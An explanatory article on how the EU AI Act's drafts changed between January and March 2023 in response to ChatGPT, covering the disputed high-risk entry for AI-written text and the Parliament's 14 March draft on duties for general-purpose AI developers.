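# The EU AI Act, January to March 2023: ChatGPT and the European Parliament's negotiations

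## What was settled about the AI Act when 2023 began, and what was still open?

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. It binds companies that put AI systems on the EU market, including companies from outside Europe, and sets stricter duties for riskier uses. In the first three months of 2023 it was still a draft. The governments of the member states had agreed on the text they wanted, but the European Parliament's negotiators were still trying to finish theirs while ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, was becoming a mass product. Much of the difficulty that followed arose because the Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the purpose their makers intended.

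### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of a law. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, and the Parliament, elected by EU citizens, must then approve it in identical wording. Each first works out its own position. In the Council, the country holding the six-month rotating presidency drafts compromises until enough governments accept one. The Council reached its position on the AI Act, called the "general approach", on 6 December 2022. In the Parliament, committees prepare a report and the full house votes on it. Negotiators from the two bodies then settle their differences in meetings with the Commission, called trilogues.

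Trilogues cannot start until both the Council and Parliament have positions. According to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022), the official record of the ministers' meeting, the Council could start negotiating once Parliament had adopted its own text. After the meeting, the timetable therefore depended on Parliament.

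A regulation can also leave details for the Commission to fix later, in what EU law calls an implementing act. Under the usual procedure, the Commission drafts the act and a committee of officials from the member states votes on it. Parliament has no vote. The Council chose to use an implementing act for general-purpose AI, the drafters' term for AI that can serve many different tasks.

### Risk classes and intended purpose

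The Act divides uses of AI into four classes, summarised in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). It bans a few practices that carry an unacceptable risk, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal but must meet the requirements that make up most of the text. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements; for instance, people talking to a chatbot must be told that it is a machine. All other uses are free of specific obligations. Risto Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, contrasts software that screens job applicants, which could face strict duties, with a spam filter, which would not.

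In the drafts, a system could be high-risk either because it belonged to a product that already needed an outside safety check under EU product law, or because its use appeared in Annex III, a list covering fields such as recruitment and law enforcement. The second route depended on the system's "intended purpose". The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text behind the general approach, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as shown by what the provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

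The duties themselves also depended on the intended purpose. A provider of a high-risk system had to identify the likely risks in view of that purpose, and test the system against metrics and thresholds appropriate to it. These duties are demanding but clear for a company selling a CV-screening tool, because it knows who will use the tool and on whom, and can decide in advance what rate of wrongful rejections is too high. A company whose system will write a poem or rank job applicants, depending on what the user types, has no single purpose on which to base its risk assessment and tests.

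Gstrein and colleagues argue that a general-purpose system cannot be assigned to a risk class by its purpose, because it has no specific one. Speakers at a Mozilla event in late 2022, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), attributed this problem to the Act's origins in product-safety law, which is designed for products with a particular use. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, judged the risk-based approach too limited, both because these systems lack a specific context and because tools this open and easy to steer can spread into far more uses than earlier AI.

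The Act would still have covered some uses of chatbots. A firm that built one into a hiring product, for example, would have had the same obligations as any other provider of a high-risk system. It was unclear what, if anything, the Act would require of the company that had trained the chatbot and knew the most about what had gone into it.

### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

Lawmakers had been arguing for a year before ChatGPT existed about how the Act should treat AI that cuts across the high-risk categories. Uuk recalls that the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit he works for, and others warned in the public consultation of August 2021 that the proposal made no provision for such AI. This is a participant's account, written five years later, but it is broadly consistent with the Council's first compromise text, which came out three months after the consultation and already had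 an article on the subject.

The Slovenian presidency issued that text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), on 29 November 2021. Under its new Article 52a, general-purpose systems did not count as having an intended purpose, so putting one on the market or using one triggered none of the Act's requirements. Anyone who put such a system on the market under their own name for a regulated use, or built it into a product with such a use, became the provider and took on the full set of duties. The same rules applied to open-source software.

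Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* read the Slovenian presidency's text as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) was slightly more careful, describing such systems as excluded unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. Looking back, Uuk generously describes the text as suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. The presidency did give these systems their own article, but it kept their makers free of duties and left their customers responsible for the training data and testing of systems they had not built.

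The French presidency reversed the position in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which it sent to the other governments on 13 May 2022. It replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c, saying it wanted a better balance between the makers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems who use them. The new duties covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider would have had to manage risks, govern the training data, write technical documentation, supply instructions, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and security. The presidency left out record-keeping and human oversight, which were required for ordinary high-risk systems, presumably because both depend on how somebody deploys the system.

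Under the French draft, wherever one of these requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, the provider was to read that as the system's "possible use" as a high-risk system. This change at least let the existing rules apply to a system without an intended purpose. But the possible high-risk uses of a capable language model cover a large part of Annex III, and a provider who followed the wording literally would have had to assess them all.

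Small and medium-sized companies were exempt altogether. Any other provider could exempt itself by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it later learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse, it had to act.

### What the general approach fixed and what it postponed

The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and kept the French structure, but the requirements for general-purpose systems would no longer apply directly. On paper its version was wider, since it applied the whole chapter of high-risk requirements to these systems, including human oversight. But the requirements would bind nobody until the Commission adopted an implementing act to "specify and adapt" them, which it had to do within 18 months of the law entering into force. The Commission had to consult and carry out a detailed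 impact assessment first, and to take account of the systems' characteristics, technical feasibility and market developments. In the cover note to the ministers, officials also argued for this route because it left the member states the final say on how the requirements would apply.

The governments did settle that providers would assess their own compliance, by checking their technical documentation and development process, without needing approval from an outside body. Providers would also have to monitor the system after its release and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years. They would have to give companies building high-risk products on their systems the information needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets. Like the main requirements, however, self-assessment and monitoring would not apply until the implementing act was adopted, and the Commission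 could adopt further acts on what information providers had to share.

The exemption remained, with somewhat tighter wording. A provider that excluded "all" high-risk uses in its instructions was exempt from these duties, again unless it had sufficient reasons to think that people might misuse the system. It is hard to guess how a regulator would have applied that condition to a chatbot with users in every line of work.

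ChatGPT played no part in shaping the Council's position. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* traced the use of implementing acts to earlier Czech drafts. The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final text on 18 November 2022, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and sent it unchanged to the ministers, who met on 6 December. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

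The Council's definition was probably still wide enough to cover ChatGPT. It included systems that the provider intends for generally applicable functions, such as question answering and translation. In the copy of their essay on the website of AlgoSoc, a research programme, Helberger and Diakopoulos took the definition to include both ChatGPT and the image generator Dall-E. If the general approach had become law unchanged, OpenAI would therefore have had duties whose content nobody could yet state. The Act as a whole would also have taken longer to apply, because the Council's transition period was 36 months after entry into force, compared with 24 in the Commission's proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *EU AI Policy and Regulation*.

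### Where Parliament stood

Parliament had no agreed text on general-purpose AI. Two of its committees shared the lead on the Act, and each had a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, was rapporteur for the internal market and consumer protection committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, was rapporteur for the civil liberties, justice and home affairs committee. Three more committees, for legal affairs, industry and culture, had a say in parts of the Act.

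The two co-rapporteurs presented their joint draft report in April 2022 with no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future noted in its chronology of the debate. The French presidency circulated its three articles on the subject weeks later, so a general lack of interest in Brussels cannot explain the omission. The co-rapporteurs may have meant to leave the matter to the amendment stage, or may not have agreed on it yet.

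IAPP's *MEPs release compromise amendments to AI Act* put the number of amendments that reached the two committees at more than 3,000. That is too many to vote on one by one, so the two co-rapporteurs merge competing amendments into compromise texts, article by article, and negotiate them with the shadow rapporteurs, who represent the other political groups. A compromise text shows what the co-rapporteurs think a majority might accept. It is not yet Parliament's position, and they can still withdraw or rewrite it.

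Parliament's co-rapporteurs hoped to finish quickly. The Council's papers from November 2022 put the committee vote in the first quarter of 2023. MLex's *EU's Artificial Intelligence Act may clear European Parliament by 30 March 2023* (2023), published on 16 January, gave the end of March as a possible date for the vote of the full Parliament. The law firm Bird & Bird, in its *Artificial intelligence* briefing, expected only the committee vote by then, with the plenary vote between 17 and 20 April. It reported that Parliament was still working on a "possible text" for general-purpose AI. The co-rapporteurs therefore had a few months at most to decide whether to accept the Council's postponement or write duties for the makers of these systems into the law itself.

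### A source with a stake

Negotiators' offices circulated the compromise texts among themselves, and the public learned of them mostly from journalists who had obtained copies. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes every two weeks, summarises that reporting. The first part of each issue covers the legislative process in the institutions, and the second, "Analyses", summarises position papers, press articles and studies from all sides. Issue 19, for the two weeks from 29 November 2022, opens with the Council's general approach and includes one sentence there on general-purpose AI, reporting that implementing acts would deal with it. The issue does not mention ChatGPT, which was then less than two weeks old.

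Uuk relied on press reports for documents that the institutions had not published. In a July 2023 issue of the newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, the items on the Spanish presidency's negotiating papers come from Luca Bertuzzi of the news site Euractiv, and one on Belgium's plans comes from Pieter Haeck of Politico. When the newsletter and Euractiv agree about a leaked draft, the agreement is often not independent confirmation, because both accounts rest on Euractiv's reporting.

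The institute was also a party to the dispute. It works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies and is listed in the EU's transparency register of lobbying organisations. According to his own author's note, Uuk helped shape the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI. In the July 2023 issue he set out the institute's demands for the trilogues and disclosed that he worked there. The institute wanted the builders of general-purpose systems to bear most of the responsibility, and outside assessors to check their compliance. It also wanted to stop large companies from avoiding their duties by declaring high-risk uses off limits, as the Council's exit clause would have allowed.

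## What did the January and February drafts change, and why did AI-written text become a dispute?

Co-rapporteurs Benifei and Tudorache circulated their compromise texts in batches, and the January texts barely addressed generative AI. In early February the two proposed adding AI-written text to the high-risk list, and people well outside Parliament began to argue over that entry.

### The drafts from January to early March

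The January texts dealt mostly with the "users" of high-risk systems, meaning companies and public bodies that use AI in their work. On 11 January the co-rapporteurs discussed a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems, co-rapporteurs discuss inclusion of a fundamental rights impact*, it would cover matters such as the risks to particular groups of people and the effect on the environment. Inside Privacy quotes a draft dated 16 January that would have required users to carry out this assessment before using a system. Users would also have had to tell people when a high-risk system helped make decisions about them, and employers would have needed their employees' consent.

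*Highlights from the Past Week*, published by the German internet industry association eco, noted a smaller addition, a transparency duty for users of generative models such as ChatGPT. General-purpose AI and the high-risk list in Annex III were still the main open questions.

On 26 January the negotiators discussed when a system should count as high-risk. Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems* describes a new text that tied the label to a risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. By mid-February, Inside Privacy reports, a system on the Annex III list would count as high-risk only if it also posed a "significant" risk of such harm.

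The co-rapporteurs circulated a new version of Annex III on 6 February. It included the entry on AI-written text and widened the items on biometrics to cover emotion recognition and, according to PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, apps such as Lensa, which makes avatars from a person's face. The accompanying definitions left out the most important one, that of AI itself, which the negotiators had "parked" again, according to eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks*. Drafts dated 15 February added bans on predicting crime by profiling people and on building facial recognition databases from scraped images. They also kept open-source systems outside the Act until someone put them into service or charged for them.

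The shadow rapporteurs set aside five hours on 15 February to settle these points but got through only half the agenda. Nine days later the co-rapporteurs sent round revised versions of nearly all the batches, which Luca Bertuzzi obtained for Euractiv. Bertuzzi (2023), in *AI Act*, reported that the ban on social scoring now covered private companies. Developers who tested a high-risk system in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme supervised by an authority, could be presumed to comply with the Act when they left it. The new drafts reduced the role of the planned AI Office, a new EU body meant to centralise enforcement, to supporting joint investigations and pooling expertise, possibly because of worries about money and staff.

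The 24 February texts also dropped a requirement for developers to verify that they had obtained their training data legally. This requirement would have affected ChatGPT directly. Bertuzzi pointed out that it would have affected large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text scraped from the internet. Only a note in the margin remained, saying that the preamble would mention trade secrets, intellectual property and data protection. A preamble can guide how a court reads a law, but it does not create duties.

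A draft of 3 March finally defined an AI system, as a "machine-based system" with some autonomy that could generate "output such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The wording was close to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The draft deleted the list of programming techniques by which the Commission had defined AI. The two texts quoted by Bird & Bird show that it also dropped "content", the first of the Commission's examples of output, which was odd at a time when AI-written text was in dispute. A chatbot would still have counted as an AI system, because "such as" left the list of outputs open.

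The co-rapporteurs were still drafting their provisions on general-purpose AI. A March issue of eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks* reported that they had dropped a mid-month political meeting and scheduled technical meetings instead, to avoid a repeat of 15 February. *AI Act's definition of 'high risk' is final obstacle to a deal* (Wallace, 2023) reported that one of the two told MLex the talks on the law's scope had been "intense", but that he hoped for a deal within a couple of weeks.

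### The entry on AI-written text

Unlike most entries in Annex III, the new one applied to a kind of output in any field. The 15 February version, quoted by Inside Privacy, covered systems meant to produce, "on the basis of limited human input", complex text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Its examples were news and opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific articles.

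The entry's only exception was for systems used "exclusively" for content that somebody reviewed, and that a person or company was liable for publishing or had editorial responsibility for. A newspaper whose editors checked every machine-written article would have met both conditions.

A companion entry covered deepfakes, meaning audio or video made to pass as authentic in which real people appear to say or do things they never said or did. Systems used only for evidently artistic or fictional works, such as films, were exempt. Eco reported that image generators like DALL-E 2 would also be high-risk, but the wording of 15 February mentions only audio and video. The Commission's proposal had only required deepfakes to be labelled.

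The aim was presumably to stop disinformation at scale. A language model can write thousands of plausible news stories at almost no cost, and the exception applies when an editor is responsible for what is published, a safeguard those stories would lack. Days after the proposal, Helberger and Diakopoulos wrote an essay on the Act that interpreted the proposal's central concern as a lack of authenticity.

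It was unclear which systems the entry covered, because "a person" could mean either the user or someone who read the text later. Someone who types a request into ChatGPT knows that a machine is answering, so the text does not falsely appear human to them. If the phrase meant a later reader, the entry could cover almost anything a good language model wrote. The entry also kept the phrase "intended to be used", so the company's stated purpose still mattered, and OpenAI could have argued that it did not intend ChatGPT to deceive anyone.

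### Two test cases

The entry classified systems rather than individual texts, so a single harmless letter would not have settled how ChatGPT ranked. A clerk might ask ChatGPT for a letter telling a customer that an appointment has moved, then read it before sending it. That letter is hardly complex text by the standard of novels and scientific articles. But other people use ChatGPT to write articles and scripts, and OpenAI cannot ensure that they check the results, so it could not have relied on an exception for systems used "exclusively" with human review.

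If ChatGPT was high-risk for that reason, the clerk's employer became the user of a high-risk system. Under the January text, the employer would then have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before anyone in the office used ChatGPT to draft a letter. A firm selling a tool only for business letters, and requiring an employee to approve each one, would have had a better case for exemption. Even then, the exemption's wording would have fit poorly, because business letters are not normally published.

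The significant-risk requirement might have helped. The maker of the letter tool could easily have argued that the tool threatened nobody's health, safety or rights. That argument is much harder to make for ChatGPT, because the system that moves the appointment will also answer questions about chest pain.

A website that posts machine-generated news articles is an easier case. News is the entry's first example, no editor reviews the articles, and readers will assume that a journalist wrote them. The site's system would have been high-risk if it also posed a significant risk of harm, as it presumably would if it invented reports about a vaccine but not if it reported football results. The operator might have avoided the high-risk classification by labelling the articles as machine-written, since they would then no longer have falsely appeared human, though the label would not have made them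 more accurate.

The entry therefore worked adequately for single-purpose products, which the Act could already handle, but poorly for ChatGPT, which everyone had in mind.

### The argument over harmless uses

Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, had said by early February that the proposed rules would aim to address concerns about ChatGPT's risks. *EU lawmakers aim for common position on draft AI rules by early March*, a Reuters report by Mukherjee and Foo, attributes nothing more specific to him, and his remark did not commit the Commission to the high-risk list.

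Tudorache said more in the same report. He expected ChatGPT and other general-purpose systems to make "exponential leaps forward" during the year, and said that lawmakers were trying to write some basic principles on what made such AI distinct. He evidently did not consider the entry in Annex III sufficient. Asked about the fear that regulation would raise costs and stifle innovation, he said that if the Act had that effect, "we will be severely missing our objective".

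In *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU Is Regulating by Outrage* (2023), the Center for Data Innovation listed five tools that it expected the proposal to cover, including the writing assistant Grammarly, the speech-writing tool Speechmate and GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code. These are not good examples. Grammarly mostly corrects what a person has already written, which is hard to call "limited human input", and the drafters probably did not think of computer code as text that might falsely appear authentic. Speechmate fits the wording better, though a speaker normally reads the speech before giving it and takes responsibility for it. The piece mentions neither the exception for human review nor the requirement of a significant risk.

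The think tank's better argument was that there is nothing wrong with a machine writing part of a novel, but there is with a machine inventing content for a scientific journal. The entry listed novels and scientific articles together, though a reader who discovers that a machine wrote a thriller has lost very little. The significant-risk condition could have separated the two in practice, but every provider would have had to argue its own case.

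Tiulkanov's *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage* replied that the think tank had missed the exception for reviewed text. Tiulkanov understood the proposal as aimed at systems that deceive people by not disclosing that a computer wrote the text when this is not evident. He relied on Bertuzzi's reporting because he had not seen the amendments. His reading suits a specialised product well but a general chatbot less well, because the chatbot's provider cannot promise that every user will review the text or disclose its origin.

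Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, wanted generative AI on the high-risk list and called it unfortunate for citizens that the question was still open. It conceded that the excitement came more from mass popularity than from any scientific breakthrough, but it was concerned because the potential for harm grew with the number of users. High-risk status would also have required the company that trained the system to meet certain duties before release, when no one else could examine the data. The Council's general approach had left those duties for the Commission to define later.

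Inside Parliament, the proposal came from a Social Democrat and a liberal, and the centre-right was in less of a hurry. Axel Voss, who negotiated for the European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, wanted to "take more time for a reasonable result", eco reported in the week the new Annex III appeared. When the committees voted in May, he complained in EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023) that some people seemed to have "a fear-driven approach" to AI. The doubts did not follow party lines exactly. Coulter and Mukhurjee report that Svenja Hahn, a German member of Tudorache's own Renew group, told Reuters there had been calls inside and outside Parliament to ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk. She called the compromise, which did neither, "innovation-friendly".

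### Two proposals from legal scholars

Helberger and Diakopoulos published their essay on 16 February, the day after the unfinished meeting. They objected to both ways they saw of fitting a system like ChatGPT into the existing risk classes. If the high-risk duties applied only once somebody used the system in a high-risk field, they would come too late, because biases and unlawfully used material in the training data would already have spread into many products. If every generative system counted as high-risk because somebody might use it in such a field, the law would over-regulate.

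They proposed a "general-risk" category with its own duties. One would address "extraction fairness", their term for whether developers may take people's work on a huge scale without telling or paying them. Another would make providers of very large models regularly look for harm to society and reduce it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires this of the largest platforms and search engines. They also wanted regulators to examine the terms that providers impose on their customers. OpenAI's own list of riskier uses, which included finance and news, did not match the Act's.

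The February entry supports much of this criticism. It ignored scale, so it would have treated a text generator with fifty customers the same as ChatGPT. Its focus on authenticity also missed harms that the essay mentions, such as people relying too much on ChatGPT's legal knowledge, because bad legal advice does the same damage when the reader knows a machine wrote it. On training data, Parliament moved in the opposite direction from the essay. Eight days after the essay appeared, the co-rapporteurs removed the check on whether developers had obtained their data legally.

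The essay's own proposal, however, left much open. It rightly placed generative AI in a general-risk category but did not settle how demanding the duties should be, and it proposed a monitoring duty for "very large" models without setting a threshold. But under this proposal, no one would have to decide in advance whether a chatbot was for writing letters or news.

Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European New School of Digital Studies, published a first set of proposals with Andreas Engel and Theresa List on 20 January in Verfassungsblog's *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023). They pointed out that the EU had been preparing far-reaching rules for such models since the spring of 2022, which few people had noticed. Hacker, Engel and Mauer's longer paper, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), followed in February.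 It argued that the law should focus on concrete high-risk applications and leave the pre-trained model mostly alone. The paper distinguished between developers, the companies that deploy their models, professional users and private users, so that each group could have duties suited to its role. It recommended transparency and risk-management duties, and accepted that rules against discrimination might apply to developers directly.

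Under this approach, the clerk's letter would not be high-risk, because it only moves an appointment. The unsupervised news site would mainly be the responsibility of whoever runs it. The February entry did roughly the opposite for a general chatbot, by making the provider's classification depend on what other people later did with the text.

Hacker and colleagues also proposed extending the Digital Services Act's content moderation rules to generative models, so that people could report harmful output and the company would have to act on it. The Act deals with platforms that host or rank what others post, and a chatbot's answer to a private question appears on no such platform. Without the extension, the Center for Data Innovation's advice to leave misinformation to the Act would have left the answer itself uncovered.

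The two proposals differ most over what the law can usefully require of developers before they know how people will use their models. Helberger and Diakopoulos have the stronger case on training data, which customers cannot repair, and Hacker and colleagues' concession on discrimination supports that case. Regulating the deployer makes more sense for harms that depend on where a model is used, such as on an unedited news site.

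### What became of the listing

On 26 April, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported, citing people close to the negotiations, that the co-rapporteurs had deleted the entry from Annex III and that systems would not be high-risk simply for being general-purpose. Since 14 March the co-rapporteurs had been working from their own draft, which set separate obligations for general-purpose AI.

Part of the wording survived into Parliament's May text, which, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), defined generative AI as systems specifically intended to generate content "such as complex text, images, audio, or video". The phrase "complex text" now helped to identify models with separate obligations, whether or not a reader might mistake the output for human work. The high-risk list also grew in May, but the new entries were narrower. The additions named in European Parliament's *AI Act*,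 a press release on the committee vote, include systems for influencing voters in political campaigns and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms.

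## What would the 14 March draft have required of companies such as OpenAI?

On 14 March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache shared their first draft on general-purpose AI. The draft placed duties directly on the companies that develop such systems, whether or not a customer had yet put them to a high-risk use. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on the same day. Euractiv reported on the draft at once, and *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023) summarised that report in Fortune a day later.

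Parliament's talks were still progressing slowly on 10 March, when Visser (2023) interviewed Tudorache about how he wanted to define AI and why the discussion was so difficult. Four days later, the co-rapporteurs had a definition of general-purpose AI.

### The definition

The draft defined a general-purpose system as one trained "on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable "to a wide range of tasks". GPT-4 clearly met this definition.

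The Council's definition had instead relied on a list of general functions. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that this wording might even cover linear regression, a basic statistical method for fitting a line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the Council's definition and another 13% were not sure, though very few of those companies can have been building anything like GPT-4.

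The March wording would have excluded most of them. A dictation app recognises speech, which the Council counted as a general function, but its maker designed it for one task. A regression model that estimates house prices from a few thousand sales would have met none of the three conditions.

The wording was still vague in places. It gave no number for "at scale", and "designed" made the developer's intention matter again, though OpenAI could hardly have denied that it meant GPT-4 to be general. Products built on a general model were harder to classify. Uuk and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, in which players could reach the model's other abilities by typing the right prompts. GPT-3 would have counted as general-purpose under the March definition, but the game probably would not have, even though a determined player could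 use it for much the same things.

Parliament later used almost the same sentence to define a "foundation model" and gave "general purpose AI system" a looser meaning, as the definitions quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* show. In *FLI Position Paper*, which sets out the Future of Life Institute's demands for the trilogues, Brakel and Uuk (2023) objected to the phrase "broad data at scale" in that later text. They expected some developers to train general systems in simulated environments, which rely less on enormous datasets.

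### The developer's duties

The draft extended some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, according to Raiffeisen Bank International's *AI Act and ChatGPT*. Developers would have had to design, test and analyse their systems in line with risk-management rules meant to protect safety, fundamental rights and EU values.

The draft would have required external auditors to examine a system's performance, predictability, interpretability and safety. This went well beyond the Council's text, under which providers would have assessed themselves. Interpretability, meaning how far people can explain why a system produces a given output, would have been the hardest to audit. Nobody in 2023 could explain in any detail why GPT-4 chose one answer over another, so auditors could have reported little about it. Predictability is easier to measure, but a predictable system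 can still give wrong answers.

OpenAI would have had to document **risks that it could not mitigate**. ChatGPT's false answers were an obvious candidate. Brakel and Uuk note that it fabricated answers in ways its developers could not predict, especially in longer texts, and had no built-in way of alerting the user. Documenting this flaw would have warned companies building on the model. But the duty could cover only risks that OpenAI had found, and Uuk and colleagues point out that people discover some of a large model's abilities only when they give it a particular kind of input.

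**Bias in the training data.** Developers would have had to identify possible biases in their datasets and mitigate them. Some biases can be identified without knowing how a customer will use the model. Brakel and Uuk cite research showing that large language models associate Muslims with violence, a defect in nearly any use. Other biases depend on the task. A model trained mostly on text about male engineers may write good summaries of engineering papers and still rank female applicants too low.

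This check also could not replace the one the co-rapporteurs had dropped in February, on whether developers had obtained their data legally, because a balanced dataset can still contain thousands of pirated books.

**Common benchmarks.** The draft called for international compliance benchmarks and, according to Raiffeisen Bank International's summary, cost-effective guidance on measuring compliance. Public bodies would presumably have done most of this work. Without shared benchmarks, each developer could have picked tests on which its model did well. But Uuk and colleagues warn that many existing benchmarks go unused and that some measure their targets misleadingly. Regulators would also have had to decide what score was good enough.

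A company that substantially modified a general-purpose system it distributed or deployed would have counted as the provider of a high-risk system. Meyer presumed this would include Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor.

Read literally, the rule would have made a publisher that retrained GPT-4 to write recipes a high-risk provider. The co-rapporteurs probably did not intend that. Under Parliament's later Article 28, as Brakel and Uuk describe it, a modification counted only if it made a system high-risk that had not been so before.

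Even the narrower rule needed a test for what counted as "substantial". A customer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data, or put long instructions in front of every request. The instructions may change the system's behaviour just as much without changing the model itself. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a study of how the final law divides these duties, Teichmann (2026) treats companies that fine-tune a model and companies that integrate it into a product as separate actors.

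### A CV-screening tool under three texts

Suppose a small firm uses GPT-4 to build a tool that scores job applications, and sells the tool to employers. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Council's general approach and the March draft. The three texts differ mainly in what they would require of OpenAI.

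The 2021 proposal placed no duties on OpenAI as the developer of the underlying model. A firm that built a product on GPT-4 would have carried every duty, including responsibility for the model's training data, which it had never seen.

Under the Council's Article 23a, the firm was still the provider because it had put a general-purpose system on the market as a high-risk one. OpenAI's main duties would not have applied until the Commission adopted an implementing act. Meyer overlooked this delay when he judged the Council and Parliament to be "on roughly the same page".

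If OpenAI had used the Council's exemption and ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, the firm would have violated OpenAI's terms by building its product, and would have had no help from OpenAI. OpenAI could also no longer have openly sold to recruiters, or to anyone else with a use on the high-risk list.

Under the March draft, OpenAI's duties would have depended on how GPT-4 was trained, what it was designed for and how easily people could adapt it, not on the firm itself. A sentence in the instructions would have changed none of these, so it would not have changed OpenAI's duties.

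| Duty | 2021 proposal | Council's general approach | March draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the CV tool's risks and testing it | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Checking GPT-4's training data for bias | The firm, without access to the data | OpenAI, after an implementing act | OpenAI |
| Assessing GPT-4 itself | Nobody | OpenAI, after an implementing act | Outside auditors |
| Documenting risks in GPT-4 that OpenAI cannot mitigate | Nobody | Left to the implementing act | OpenAI |
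| Effect of excluding all high-risk uses | None, as OpenAI has no duties to avoid | Frees OpenAI, unless it has reason to expect misuse | None under the definition |

Now suppose the tool gives low scores to people who took time off to raise children. The firm can discover this by comparing the scores of applications that are identical except for the career gap. It can then change its instructions to the model, fine-tune the model or add a rule that ignores gaps. It cannot retrain GPT-4 or find out whether the problem started in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI can do both, but it does not know what score gets an applicant rejected and may never think to test for career gaps. The March draft would have obliged both companies to look for such problems, which seems right to the extent that each can detect things the other cannot.

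The draft dealt less well with an employer who skips the tool and pastes applications into ChatGPT. The employer has not modified anything, so the modification rule would not apply. The Council's Article 23a probably handled this case better, because it also covered anyone who put a general-purpose system into service as a high-risk one.

### Who should carry the burden

In mid-April, Hendrix described the classification of risk along the chain of developers and deployers as one of the points of contention in the Act (*Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, 2023). The argument predated the March draft. Tudorache later told Euronews that the Council had already concentrated on this "value chain" in 2022 (*EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, 2023).

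The large developers wanted the duties to fall on the companies that choose a high-risk use. *For those with promises to keep*, a blog post critical of the developers, lists Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, among those who said this, and cites a February 2023 publication by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. The US government made a similar argument in an unsigned paper on the Council's draft of September 2022, objecting that applying the risk-management duties to every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult". The lobbying therefore began before ChatGPT existed and was first aimed at the Council's text.

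The developers' best argument is that they do not know every purpose their models will be used for. OpenAI cannot set an acceptable error rate for a CV-screening tool it does not know about. The deployer knows the setting and can decide not to use the model.

ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, replied that EU product-safety law already deals with this by covering a product's reasonably foreseeable use as well as its intended one. That is convincing for CV screening, since anyone who sells a model that reads and ranks text can foresee that somebody will give it job applications. But the argument goes a little too far, because it would again require a developer to assess much of the high-risk list, as under the French presidency's draft. The March draft mostly avoided this by basing its requirements on the model's own properties, such as its predictability and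 the bias in its data.

The Future of Life Institute's case was that the builders of general-purpose systems, in Brakel and Uuk's words, "have the necessary financial resources and knowledge to comply". Most of their customers are small companies with neither. Brakel and Uuk also argued that a clear division of duties would make it easier for those customers to switch to European suppliers later, but they offered little evidence for this beyond a comparison with cloud computing, where customers find it hard to leave their provider.

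ALLAI made a stronger argument for putting duties on the developer. When a few models inform more and more decisions, their errors spread with them. If fifty recruitment tools run on GPT-4 and GPT-4 undervalues people with career gaps, an applicant may get the same unfair result from every employer that uses one of those tools. The fifty firms could each try to patch the fault, but some would fail or never notice it, whereas a correction by OpenAI would reach all of them.

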